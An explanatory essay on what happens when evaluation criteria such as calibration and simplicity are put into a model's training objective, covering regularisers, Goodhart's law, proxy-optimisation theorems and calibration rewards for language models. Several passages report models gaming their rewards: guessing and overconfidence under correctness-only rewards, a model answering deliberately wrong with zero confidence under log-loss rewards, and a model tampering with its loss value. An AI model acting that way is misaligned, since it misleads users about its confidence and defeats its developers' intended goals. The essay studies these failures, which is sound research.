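# Evaluation metrics as training targets: do they change what a model is aimed at?

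## What changes when a measure of a model becomes part of its training?

In machine learning, people fit a computer program, the *model*, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They then judge the model by measurable properties, or *criteria*, such as how often its answers are right or how complicated it is. Developers can use a criterion to evaluate a finished model, and they can also include it in the formula that training optimizes. They have done both with simplicity and with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Whether including a criterion in training changes what a model is aimed at depends partly on how training works and partly on what "aimed at" means.

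### How a score gets into a model

Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its *weight*, and training means changing these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an algorithm that adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes. This happens first in *pre-training*, on billions or trillions of pieces of text, pictures or audio, and then in *post-training*, where developers refine the resulting general model for particular uses.

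To adjust anything, the algorithm needs a number. A *loss* is a number that is high when an output is bad and low when it is good. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the basic update, which in words is:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on one randomly chosen example)

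Here η is a small step size. Suppose one weight is 3, the slope there is 2, and η is 0.1. The weight moves to 2.8, and the loss on that example falls a little. Training does this to all the weights at once, repeatedly, with new examples. The algorithm follows the slope of whatever formula the developers wrote, without any check on whether the model is good in a wider sense.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model with a *reward*, a score that is high when the output is good. The model produces an answer, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Unlike a loss, which must have a slope for the algorithm to follow, a reward can be just 1 or 0, because the probability of giving each answer still changes smoothly.

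A *regulariser* is a term that developers add to penalise some property of the model, usually complexity. A standard example is the weight penalty, (λ/2) × the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Its slope at a weight w is λw, so all it does in an update is multiply every weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate. With η at 0.1 and λ at 0.01, the factor is 0.999. A weight that no example pushes back up would shrink to about 37% of its size after a thousand updates, which is why the penalty is also called weight decay. The *training objective* is the loss or reward with all such terms included.

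### Calibration and simplicity

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, of the things she calls 70% likely, 70% happen. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every score r, where R is the score she gives an event and Y = 1 means the event happens.

Take ten forecasts of rain. On five days the forecaster says 80%, and it rains on four of them. On the other five she says 60%, and it rains on two. Her 80% forecasts are exactly right and her 60% forecasts are 20 points too high. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts forecasts into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here that is half of 0 plus half of 0.2, or 0.1. (Ten forecasts are far too few to judge anybody by, since a little luck would move these numbers a lot.)

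Now consider a lazier forecaster who says 60% on all ten days. It rained on six of them, so her ECE is zero, which is better than her colleague's, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Yoon, Tee and colleagues (2023) point out in *ESD* that calibration and accuracy are independent properties of a classifier, so a model can have either without the other. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over forecasts, and lower is better. The lazy forecaster gets 0.24 and her colleague 0.22. The two forecasters therefore rank differently on the two measures, even before anyone has trained on either.

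Simplicity has no single definition. It can mean few weights, small weights, a short description (few symbols needed to write the model down), or a smooth function, whose output changes little when its input changes little. A model can be simple by one of these definitions and not by another. The function sin(1000x) takes ten characters to write, but it oscillates about 159 times between x = 0 and x = 1. A network with millions of weights may produce nearly a straight line.

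The two criteria also attach to different things, and this difference has consequences. Computing a calibration score takes the model's stated probabilities and a record of events. A forecaster can therefore improve her score by changing only what she says, with no change in what she knows. Most simplicity penalties leave no room for that. The training program reads the weights directly, and the model never reports on them. (Some smoothness penalties are exceptions, because they work on outputs.)

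### One criterion, three uses

The mildest use of a criterion is to measure a model against it and publish the result, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After training, they also asked the model for its confidence and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, which is very poor.

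People also use criteria to choose among finished models, which is largely why public benchmarks exist. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a leaderboard that ranks models by score. Choosing a model changes which one people use but doesn't change the models themselves. It still pushes later models somewhat toward the metric, because developers make adjustments after seeing their scores. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes critics' claim that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time, with models that exploit accidents of the data.

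*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts modelling competitions, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Entrants could check their progress repeatedly against the public ranking, while the final ranking used a separate test set only once. Part of the reason for the result may be that selection can only pick from existing entries, whose weights come mainly from training on other data.

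*Post-hoc recalibration* falls between evaluating a model with a measure and training it on that measure, because it uses the measure to adjust the probabilities users see without changing the model's weights. Developers fit a correction to a finished model's outputs, using held-out data. *h-calibration* (2025) contrasts this with calibration during training. The correction might turn every 90% into 75%. If it preserves the order of the probabilities, the model's top answer stays the same, and so does its accuracy.

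Putting the criterion into the training objective goes further. Damani and colleagues trained a second model with a new reward of 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence. On the same kind of question, the ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37, while accuracy hardly differed (62.1% against 63.0%). For classifiers, Yoon and colleagues minimise the ordinary loss plus λ times a calibration term. Both methods push the model towards better calibration at every update, so training can produce a well-calibrated model even if none of the existing candidates is well calibrated. But if there is an unforeseen way to score well on the criterion, training is also much more likely to find it than a comparison of a few finished models, because training takes thousands of small steps towards a better score.

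### Training on substitutes

Gradient training often cannot use the criterion that people care about. ECE is an example because it groups forecasts by confidence. A forecast that moves from 0.599 to 0.601 may change groups and take its outcome with it, so the score jumps instead of changing smoothly. Earlier researchers trained on softened versions of ECE with blurred group boundaries. Yoon and colleagues remove the groups. For each confidence level, they take all forecasts at or below it and compare the stated confidence with the observed successes. They then square the gap and average over levels. They train on this quantity but still report ECE.

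Accuracy is the more familiar case. Suppose a classifier shown a picture of a cat gives "cat" 40% and "dog" 60%. It answers "dog" and scores 0. A small change in the weights that raises "cat" to 41% still scores 0. Accuracy is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the answer flips. *On Expected Accuracy* (İrsoy, 2019) notes that it is not even continuous there. Because the gradient is zero wherever accuracy is flat, a gradient step would leave the weights unchanged. So developers usually train on *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. It falls from 0.916 at 40% to 0.892 at 41%, so its gradient can guide training even when the answer stays the same.

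A loss that substitutes for accuracy in training can also change the model in ways accuracy doesn't measure. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the classifier labels a picture correctly, from 0.51 when the right label has a probability of 60% to 0.01 at 99%, so training keeps raising the model's confidence even though accuracy on that picture can't improve. The *hinge loss*, another common substitute, stops falling once the right label leads by a set margin, as *EXACT* (2022) points out. Two models, one trained with each loss, could end up equally accurate but very differently confident. Sometimes a theorem connects the substitute to accuracy, but in general, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, practitioners use these losses heuristically and find out by trial and error how well they work. İrsoy took a more direct approach, training classifiers on expected accuracy, the probability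 that the model gives to the right label, and got accuracy comparable to or better than with cross-entropy.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. Cross-entropy is a fairly harmless proxy for accuracy, because accuracy is easy to measure afterwards to see whether the substitution worked. Cases are harder when the *intended goal*, what the designers want from the model, cannot be checked directly.

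*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measures once people use it as a target. The entry *Goodhart's Law* in FORRT's open research glossary gives Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The link can break for several reasons, and Yoon and colleagues show a mild example. Cross-entropy is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, so training on it already favours calibrated probabilities. In the paper's example, as this training continued, the ECE approached zero on the training examples but rose on fresh ones. The training ECE was therefore a very misleading sign of calibration in general. To address this, Yoon and colleagues followed earlier work and set aside a tenth of the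 training data for the calibration term alone.

### What "aimed at" can mean

"What a model is aimed at" can mean three things. The first is the best point of the training objective, which is the model with the lowest loss or highest reward among all those the weights could encode. This is a mathematical property of the objective, and one can often prove things about it without training anything. The second is the behaviour that training produces, which may fall short of the best point because there was too little data or training stopped early. The third is the *learned goal*, the goal the model itself pursues, so far as it pursues any.

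*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) has a matching vocabulary. The *base objective* is what the training algorithm uses to select among possible models. The *behavioural objective* is what the system's behaviour appears to optimise. The *mesa-objective* is what a model uses internally when it searches over possible outputs, and a model that runs no such search has none. Any system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, which can be described as perfectly optimising for behaving like a bottle cap.

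The same paper has an example that distinguishes these. An agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward in every training maze, so both are optimal and the training objective gives no reason to prefer either. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, they go to different places. Watching them there shows which behaviour training produced, but not how the agent produces it. The agent at the red object may have searched for a route to something red, or it may have followed turning habits without searching at all.

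The word "loss" makes such things easy to confuse, because people use it in four ways. It can mean the code that runs during training and changes the weights, or the mathematical function that people prove theorems about. People also speak of a loss that "represents" or "is aligned with" a goal, such as writing good novels, and of a model that "wants" to minimise its loss.

Calling a loss "aligned with" good novels could mean several things. It could mean that a model can get a low loss only by having written a good novel, that the minimum lies at good novels in some idealised version of the problem, or that training on this loss, with this network and this data, yields a model from which one can easily get good novels. These are separate claims, and the last concerns the whole training set-up, of which the loss is only one part. The definition in the paper on learned optimisation has the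 same ambiguity: "outer alignment refers to aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". The phrase is defensible as shorthand because it separates cases where the reward is high for behaviour that the designers dislike from cases where the reward was right every time and the model still picked up some other goal, and these need different fixes. But someone has to spell out what the phrase means before anyone can check whether it holds.

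Saying that a model "wants low loss" is even less precise. It could mean that the model aims to keep the number in a certain memory location small, or that it aims to make its predictions match the labels. A model that can tamper with the number could achieve the first goal without the second. Researchers dispute whether training on a score tends to produce a model that aims at the score at all.

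For the model trained with the calibration reward, the three senses of "aim" call for three kinds of evidence. Damani and colleagues locate the reward's optimum by proving that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its exact chance of being right. The model's behaviour came close to this optimum on the kind of question used in training, but much less close elsewhere. Its ECE averaged 0.21 over six other datasets, against 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone. Neither the proof nor the measurements show what goal, if any, the model learned. The same figures could come from a model that cared about candour or from one that had only picked up a habit of writing "70%" after a certain kind of hesitant reasoning.

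## When does adding a criterion change which model counts as best?

One can work out the optimum of a training objective by hand, but only after settling how the criterion relates to the intended goal.

### Part, sign or separate demand

A criterion can be *part of* the goal. People who consult a weather forecast want 70% to mean 70%, so good calibration is part of what makes a forecast good. A criterion can also be a *sign of* the goal, if designers value it only because they expect it to accompany what they want. Users of a spam filter don't care how large its weights are, but developers expect a filter with smaller weights to be simpler and so to classify new mail more accurately. Or a criterion can be a *separate demand*, unrelated to how well the model does its job. A translation program for a phone has to fit in the phone's memory, however good its translations are.

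The same criterion can be part of the goal in one project and evidence of meeting the goal in another. A phone maker penalises large models because small size is a separate requirement, while a statistician may use the identical penalty because she takes smallness as a sign of good generalisation. Similarly, forecast users treat calibration as part of the goal, while a developer may read low calibration error as evidence that a model has learned its subject.

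### Adding a weighted term

Let G be a model's score on the goal and C its score on the criterion, both between 0 and 1, with higher better. Developers train on G + λC, where λ is the weight they give the criterion. (With a loss and a penalty the signs flip and nothing else changes.) Suppose only three models are possible:

| Model | G | C | G + 0.1C | G + 0.5C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.950 | 1.150 |
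| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.980 | 1.300 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.945 | 1.325 |

Without the criterion, A and B tie. Any positive λ puts B ahead of A, with no loss on the goal. B stays the best model until λ reaches 0.05/0.15, or 1/3, where D's advantage of 0.15 on C offsets its deficit of 0.05 on G. Above that, D is the best model, and the developers give up some of the goal by choosing it. λ sets how much G they will give up for each point of C, so the threshold depends on the units. If C ran from 0 to 100, the switch would come at 1/300.

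By the same arithmetic, if D beats B on the sum, the loss in G is at most λ times the gain in C. If C lies between 0 and 1, adding λC can therefore lower the chosen model's G by at most λ. If a single model is best on both scores, it stays best at every λ. The calibration reward of Damani and colleagues comes close to this case, because at its optimum the model still gives the answer most likely to be right.

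Whether choosing D is a mistake depends on why the criterion was added. If calibration is part of the goal and G covers only the rest, λ should be the rate at which the designers would trade one for the other, and if that rate is one half, D is the better model. If G already includes calibration, adding C counts it twice. If the criterion is a separate demand, such as memory, the designers may have good reason to accept the loss of 0.05.

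A criterion that is only a sign of the goal may still be worth accepting a lower score for, because developers rarely know G. If they knew it exactly, they would learn nothing more about the goal from the sign. What they usually have is a score on training examples, and a model can reach 0.90 there partly by memorising. If simpler models keep more of their score on fresh examples, D may do better than B on those.

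When the possible models form a continuous range, even a tiny λ usually moves the best point a little. Suppose a model has one weight w, G falls off as −(w − 1)², and the added penalty is −λw². The best w is then 1/(1 + λ). With λ at 0.1, w is 0.909 and G is about 0.008 below its maximum. With λ at 0.01, w is 0.990 and G is about 0.0001 below its maximum. Making λ ten times smaller makes the drop in G more than eighty times smaller, which is why a light penalty often barely lowers G.

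Giving an added criterion a small weight is less safe when rewards accumulate over time. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can collect a large reward M by reaching its final goal, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Another state matters only as a means to the goal. Suppose the designers also give the agent a reward of M/20 for each step it spends in that state. If the time in the ordinary state lasts a thousand steps, an agent that goes for the goal averages about M/1000 per step, while one that stays in the means state averages M/20, about fifty times as much. The best policy under this reward is therefore never to reach the goal.

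Intermediate steps can be rewarded without this danger if the added reward is the discounted change in a fixed score of the agent's situation, known as a potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates the classical result that such a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Suppose the potential is a robot's closeness to a door. Leaving discounting aside, the robot earns 6 by moving from ten metres away to four and loses 6 by walking back, so it gains nothing by pacing up and down. In the standard discounted setting, the added rewards over a whole run sum to the same total whatever the robot does, so they can't change the order of the policies' scores.

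### A threshold instead of a weight

Developers could instead maximise G on the condition that C is at least 0.80. B then wins outright, because A fails the condition and D's extra 0.15 on C earns no credit. A weighted term would reward any increase in C, even above 0.80.

In this case λ = 0.2 leads to the same model. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that the right λ can always match a constraint in convex problems (roughly, smooth bowls with a single bottom), but not in general. Suppose there is a fourth model, E, with G = 0.87 and C = 0.86. No other model beats it on both scores, and a constraint of 0.85 selects it, but no λ does. At λ = 1/3, B and D both reach 1.167 and E only 1.157. Lowering λ increases B's lead over E, and raising it increases D's. The appendix to *ParetoChat* (2026) calls compromises like E *unsupported* points and warns that the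 weighted sum may miss them whenever the options are discrete or the problem is not convex, as in neural network training.

Finding a usable λ can also take a lot of compute, because each guess requires a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce an experiment that required at least half of a network's weights to be zero. Searching for the right λ took seven runs. Constrained methods can do it in one run, for instance by adjusting λ during training. λ rises while the model violates the condition and falls when the model more than satisfies it.

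In a small classification task, the average probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the twenty fixed weights tested, which covered six orders of magnitude, hit that target. The closest weight gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the moving λ. The paper acknowledges that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight, so the experiment is better evidence that fixed weights are hard to tune than that they can't work.

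They recommend constraints only for non-negotiable requirements, and weighted penalties for soft preferences and for proxies with no clear threshold. By that advice, a memory limit should be a constraint, and a part of the goal should usually be a weighted term. Signs of the goal, such as small network weights, should also be weighted terms, since nobody knows how small the weights must be. This has a slight drawback, because a sign stops tracking the goal when training keeps rewarding more of it.

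### How a sign comes apart from the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The four often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from measurement error, so it affects every inexact measure. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting the highest proxy also selects for noise. Suppose a hundred models differ in calibration and developers rank them on a few hundred questions. The top-ranked model is probably well calibrated, but it probably also got lucky. If luck and real differences contribute equally to the spread of scores, and both follow a bell curve, the model's true lead over the average will be about half its measured lead.

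With bell-shaped noise, a higher proxy score still means a better model on average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how this fails when very large errors are common compared with very large values of the goal. In milder cases, hard selection on the proxy eventually selects for almost nothing but error, and further optimisation is useless. In worse cases, the expected value of the goal falls as the proxy rises, possibly without limit.

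In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation moves the proxy outside the range where anybody observed its link with the goal. Simplicity can be such a proxy. Among networks of the usual kinds, those with somewhat smaller weights may well do better on new data. But a developer who extrapolates from this and raises the penalty on large weights without limit ends up with the simplest possible model, which has all its weights at zero and gives the same output for every input. Manheim and Garrabrant mention overly parsimonious models among the sources of extremal effects in machine learning.

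*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention, whereas the first two kinds require only selection. Suppose a developer notices that models with low calibration error also tend to know more, because good training data improves both. She then applies post-hoc recalibration to a poor model. Its calibration error drops but its knowledge doesn't change, so the measure no longer indicates how much the model knows. If she had wanted trustworthy percentages, the same step would have been a success, because calibration would have been part of her goal.

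*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goal. The standard example, which may never have happened, is a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if a client pays a contractor more for a shorter program, the contractor can move most of the code into a library that the client doesn't count. The program is then shorter by the client's measure but as hard to maintain as before.

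A criterion that is part of the goal is safer than one that is only a sign of it, because a model that actually has more of it has more of something the designers want. Measurement errors can still undermine the criterion, but the larger risk is that the model improves on it at the expense of other parts of the goal.

### Features that the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study that risk in a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The state of the world has several features, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, increasing any feature uses more of them, and no feature can fall below its minimum. An optimiser receives a proxy that includes only some of the features.

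Their opening theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every omitted feature ends at its minimum. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, which could then be used to increase a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the optimisation had not reached the best point. This proof depends on the features competing for the same resources. An omitted feature that needed no resources beyond those already used for the others would not have to fall to its minimum.

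Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving an omitted feature to its minimum need not be a disaster, and their second theorem gives conditions under which it is. The main condition is compactness, which loosely means that continuing to change the world in any direction eventually makes the result either infeasible or undesirable. If this holds and an omitted feature can fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level.

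In their example, a system recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens when the proxy contains any other pair of these features. Researchers have since measured similarly shaped curves with learned reward models.

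In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the opening theorem but disputes the explanation of when harm occurs. Neth's example is a world with two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the possible states are those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither feature below zero. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. Maximising x instead drives y to zero and leaves both x and true utility at about 4.25.

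Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 when starting from (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 when starting from (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. The theorem guarantees harm only if the minimum of y is low enough, and in this world y can't go below zero. Neth argues that compactness is too weak in this respect.

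The compactness condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. With such a function, if the standard is low enough, every feasible state counts as good enough, including states with one feature arbitrarily low, so the set of good-enough states is not compact. Yet squashing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 gives a function with a lower bound that keeps the order of the states, and maximising x still leads to the same bad corner.

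Neth proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best possible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't reach the best state, though it may still improve on the present one. *Actual Balance* is stricter. It holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, while Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

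Neth also measures the two kinds of loss. Maximising the proxy gives about 2.40 less utility here than the best state. It lowers utility by 1.75 from a start at (3, 3) and raises it by 0.25 from (2, 2). Finding and maximising the true utility function is worthwhile if the effort would reduce utility by less than 2.40.

Neth's conditions fit the cases better than compactness does, but they explain less than they may appear to. Actual Balance assumes that every state with the omitted feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The opening theorem shows that the feature is driven to its minimum, so the harm follows almost immediately. Whether the assumption holds has to be judged case by case, by asking whether the unmeasured features are in fairly good condition today and whether losing them would matter. The results also concern only the long run, as Neth acknowledges, and do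 not show when the decline begins.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the proxy regularly as conditions change. Neth replies that choosing the right replacement requires measuring the features that were too hard to measure. He more modestly suggests stopping optimisation when things get worse, but someone still has to notice that they are getting worse.

### Adding a proxy without removing the goal

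In the proof, lowering the omitted feature costs the optimiser nothing. That changes if the proxy joins the goal instead of replacing it. Take Neth's world again, but maximise (x + y) + λx. Every unit of y now counts, so the optimiser gives some up only when it gets enough x in return:

| λ | Best state (x, y) | True utility x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 0.1 | (3.39, 3.25) | 6.64 |
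| 1 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 3 | (4, 2) | 6.00 |
| 18 or more | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

At λ = 0.1 the loss is about 0.003. Moving from (3, 3) is better than staying there when λ is below 3 and worse when λ is above 3. Neth's two conditions concern features that the objective ignores, and this objective ignores none. Replacing the goal with x drove y to its minimum, but adding x to the goal does so only at an extreme weight, λ = 18.

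This reassurance depends on the formula containing the whole goal. Usually G is itself a proxy, and then the theorem applies to the sum G + λC and to every feature that both terms ignore. Suppose people value correctness, calibration and clarity equally in a model's answers, and the three compete for resources as in Neth's example, so that 2^correctness + 2^calibration + 2^clarity is at most 20. The optimum for correctness alone has a true utility of 4.17, all of it from correctness. Adding calibration at equal weight raises the true utility to 6.50. Clarity is zero in both cases, and an objective that also included it would reach 8.21.

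## What does a model learn when calibration is rewarded?

Developers who train a language model to answer questions usually give it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 on average and abstaining earns 0. The model therefore does best by always guessing, however poor the odds. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Kalai and colleagues with the point that this reward encourages guessing and so leads to high rates of hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods as fact.

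Kalai and colleagues analyse a quiz that penalises wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right averages −2.2. For any t, answering has a higher average score than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

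The 0-or-1 reward explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. It ignores stated confidence, so a guess given with 20% confidence earns as much as the same guess given with 100%. In practice, models trained this way give confidences close to 100%. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on correctness alone, nearly all its stated confidences on HotpotQA, the set of multi-paragraph questions used in its training, fell between 90% and 100%. Its accuracy there was 63.0% and its ECE was 0.37, exactly what the ECE would have been if the model had given 100% every time. The same holds for its averages on the six other datasets, where accuracy was 53.9% and ECE was 0.46.

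The model was badly overconfident before this training, with an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 elsewhere. Training on correctness lowered the ECE on HotpotQA because many more answers became right, but raised it elsewhere because confidence went up while accuracy barely moved. Nobody had trained this model to state a confidence, so the experimenters got one by adding a sentence to the end of its output.

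### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Adding a score for confidence only helps if honest confidence gets the best score. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The average penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training on this penalty would teach a model to exaggerate its confidence.

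Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, fixes this. If the true chance is p and the stated confidence is q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second part doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is now 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Log loss (cross-entropy) is also proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

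In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, we group the forecasts by stated probability. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, so lower is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, and higher is better. *Uncertainty* is o(1 − o), where o is the overall frequency.

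For the two rain forecasters, uncertainty is 0.24, since it rained on six days out of ten. The one who said 80% and 60% has a reliability of 0.02 and a resolution of 0.04, which gives her a Brier score of 0.22. The lazy forecaster has a perfect reliability of 0, but her resolution is also 0, so her score is 0.24.

A forecaster who always states the base rate (the overall frequency of right answers) is calibrated, but their stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports expected calibration error (ECE) but never uses it to decide a comparison. ECE is also not a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster can sometimes improve it by misreporting their confidence. A common check on resolution, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, is *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right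 answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a constant forecast.

A weather forecaster can't change the uncertainty term because she doesn't control the rain, but a language model that rates its own answers is forecasting whether those answers are right, so the term depends on the model's accuracy. It falls to zero if every answer is right, and also if every answer is wrong.

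### Why the likeliest answer can win

A model trained on the Brier penalty alone could therefore get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues avoid this by combining the penalty with a reward for correctness, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They prove in two steps that RLCR favours giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting confidence in it honestly.

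If an answer has probability p of being right, the correctness part of the reward averages p whatever confidence the model states. The model therefore does best by stating confidence p, which minimises the expected Brier penalty. At that confidence the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which leaves an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right always has the highest expected reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

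The second step depends on how much each term counts. Suppose developers halve the reward for correctness to emphasize calibration, but keep the full Brier penalty. An honest answer with probability p of being correct now earns 0.5p − p(1 − p), or p(p − 0.5), on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer, such as gibberish, still earns 0 if the model reports zero confidence in it, so the model would score higher by giving one whenever its best answer is more likely wrong than right.

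Log loss causes the same problem even when correctness has its full weight. An honest answer earns p minus the entropy of p, where the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is negative for every p below about 0.65:

| Chance of being right | Correctness + Brier | Half correctness + Brier | Correctness + log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surely wrong, stated confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.30 |
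| 40% | 0.16 | −0.04 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

For any given answer, all three rewards encourage the model to report its confidence honestly. They differ in which answer gives the model the highest expected reward. A weather forecaster doesn't face this problem under any proper scoring rule, because she can't choose which event to forecast.

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Apart from some smoothness assumptions, a reward never favours dishonesty or deliberate error if it meets three conditions:

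- At every c, c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0, where the dashes mean slopes. If the stated confidence is honest, nudging it up or down gains nothing on average.
- Raising c never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises the reward for a wrong one.
- When c is close to 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition rules out deliberate errors. For an honest model, the average reward grows with the chance of being right at a rate of f − g. Under the second condition, this gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so it only needs checking at zero confidence. With correctness plus Brier, f and g are both 0 there, which just passes. With the halved correctness reward, a right answer given with near-zero confidence gets −0.5 and a wrong one gets 0, so the reward fails. Log loss also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence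 approaches zero. Plain correctness passes only weakly, because an honest confidence report gets the same reward as any other.

The same paper proves that every such reward is a mixture of Kalai and colleagues' quizzes, plus possibly a bonus for correctness that doesn't depend on confidence. Stating a confidence of c is like taking many quizzes with different thresholds at once and answering only those whose threshold is below c. If the quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² in total and a wrong one loses c², exactly as under the RLCR reward of correctness plus Brier. RLCR therefore penalises guessing at every threshold instead of at one chosen in advance.

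### Do models find the wrong-answer strategy?

Damani and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. When trained with correctness plus log loss, it answered "−1" with zero confidence on nearly every question. Its accuracy and Brier score were both 0, and its ECE was also 0, meaning perfect calibration. When trained with correctness plus Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

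The log version did not collapse on HotpotQA, where its accuracy was 59.5% against 62.1% for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. It probably also depends on which answers the model tries, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen those. If the model rarely tries a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, training will rarely reinforce such answers, even where they would score better.

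Tan and colleagues did find the problem on ordinary question sets. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small open-weight model, on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two paragraphs at random, so that some questions lacked the necessary evidence. This was its accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
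| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

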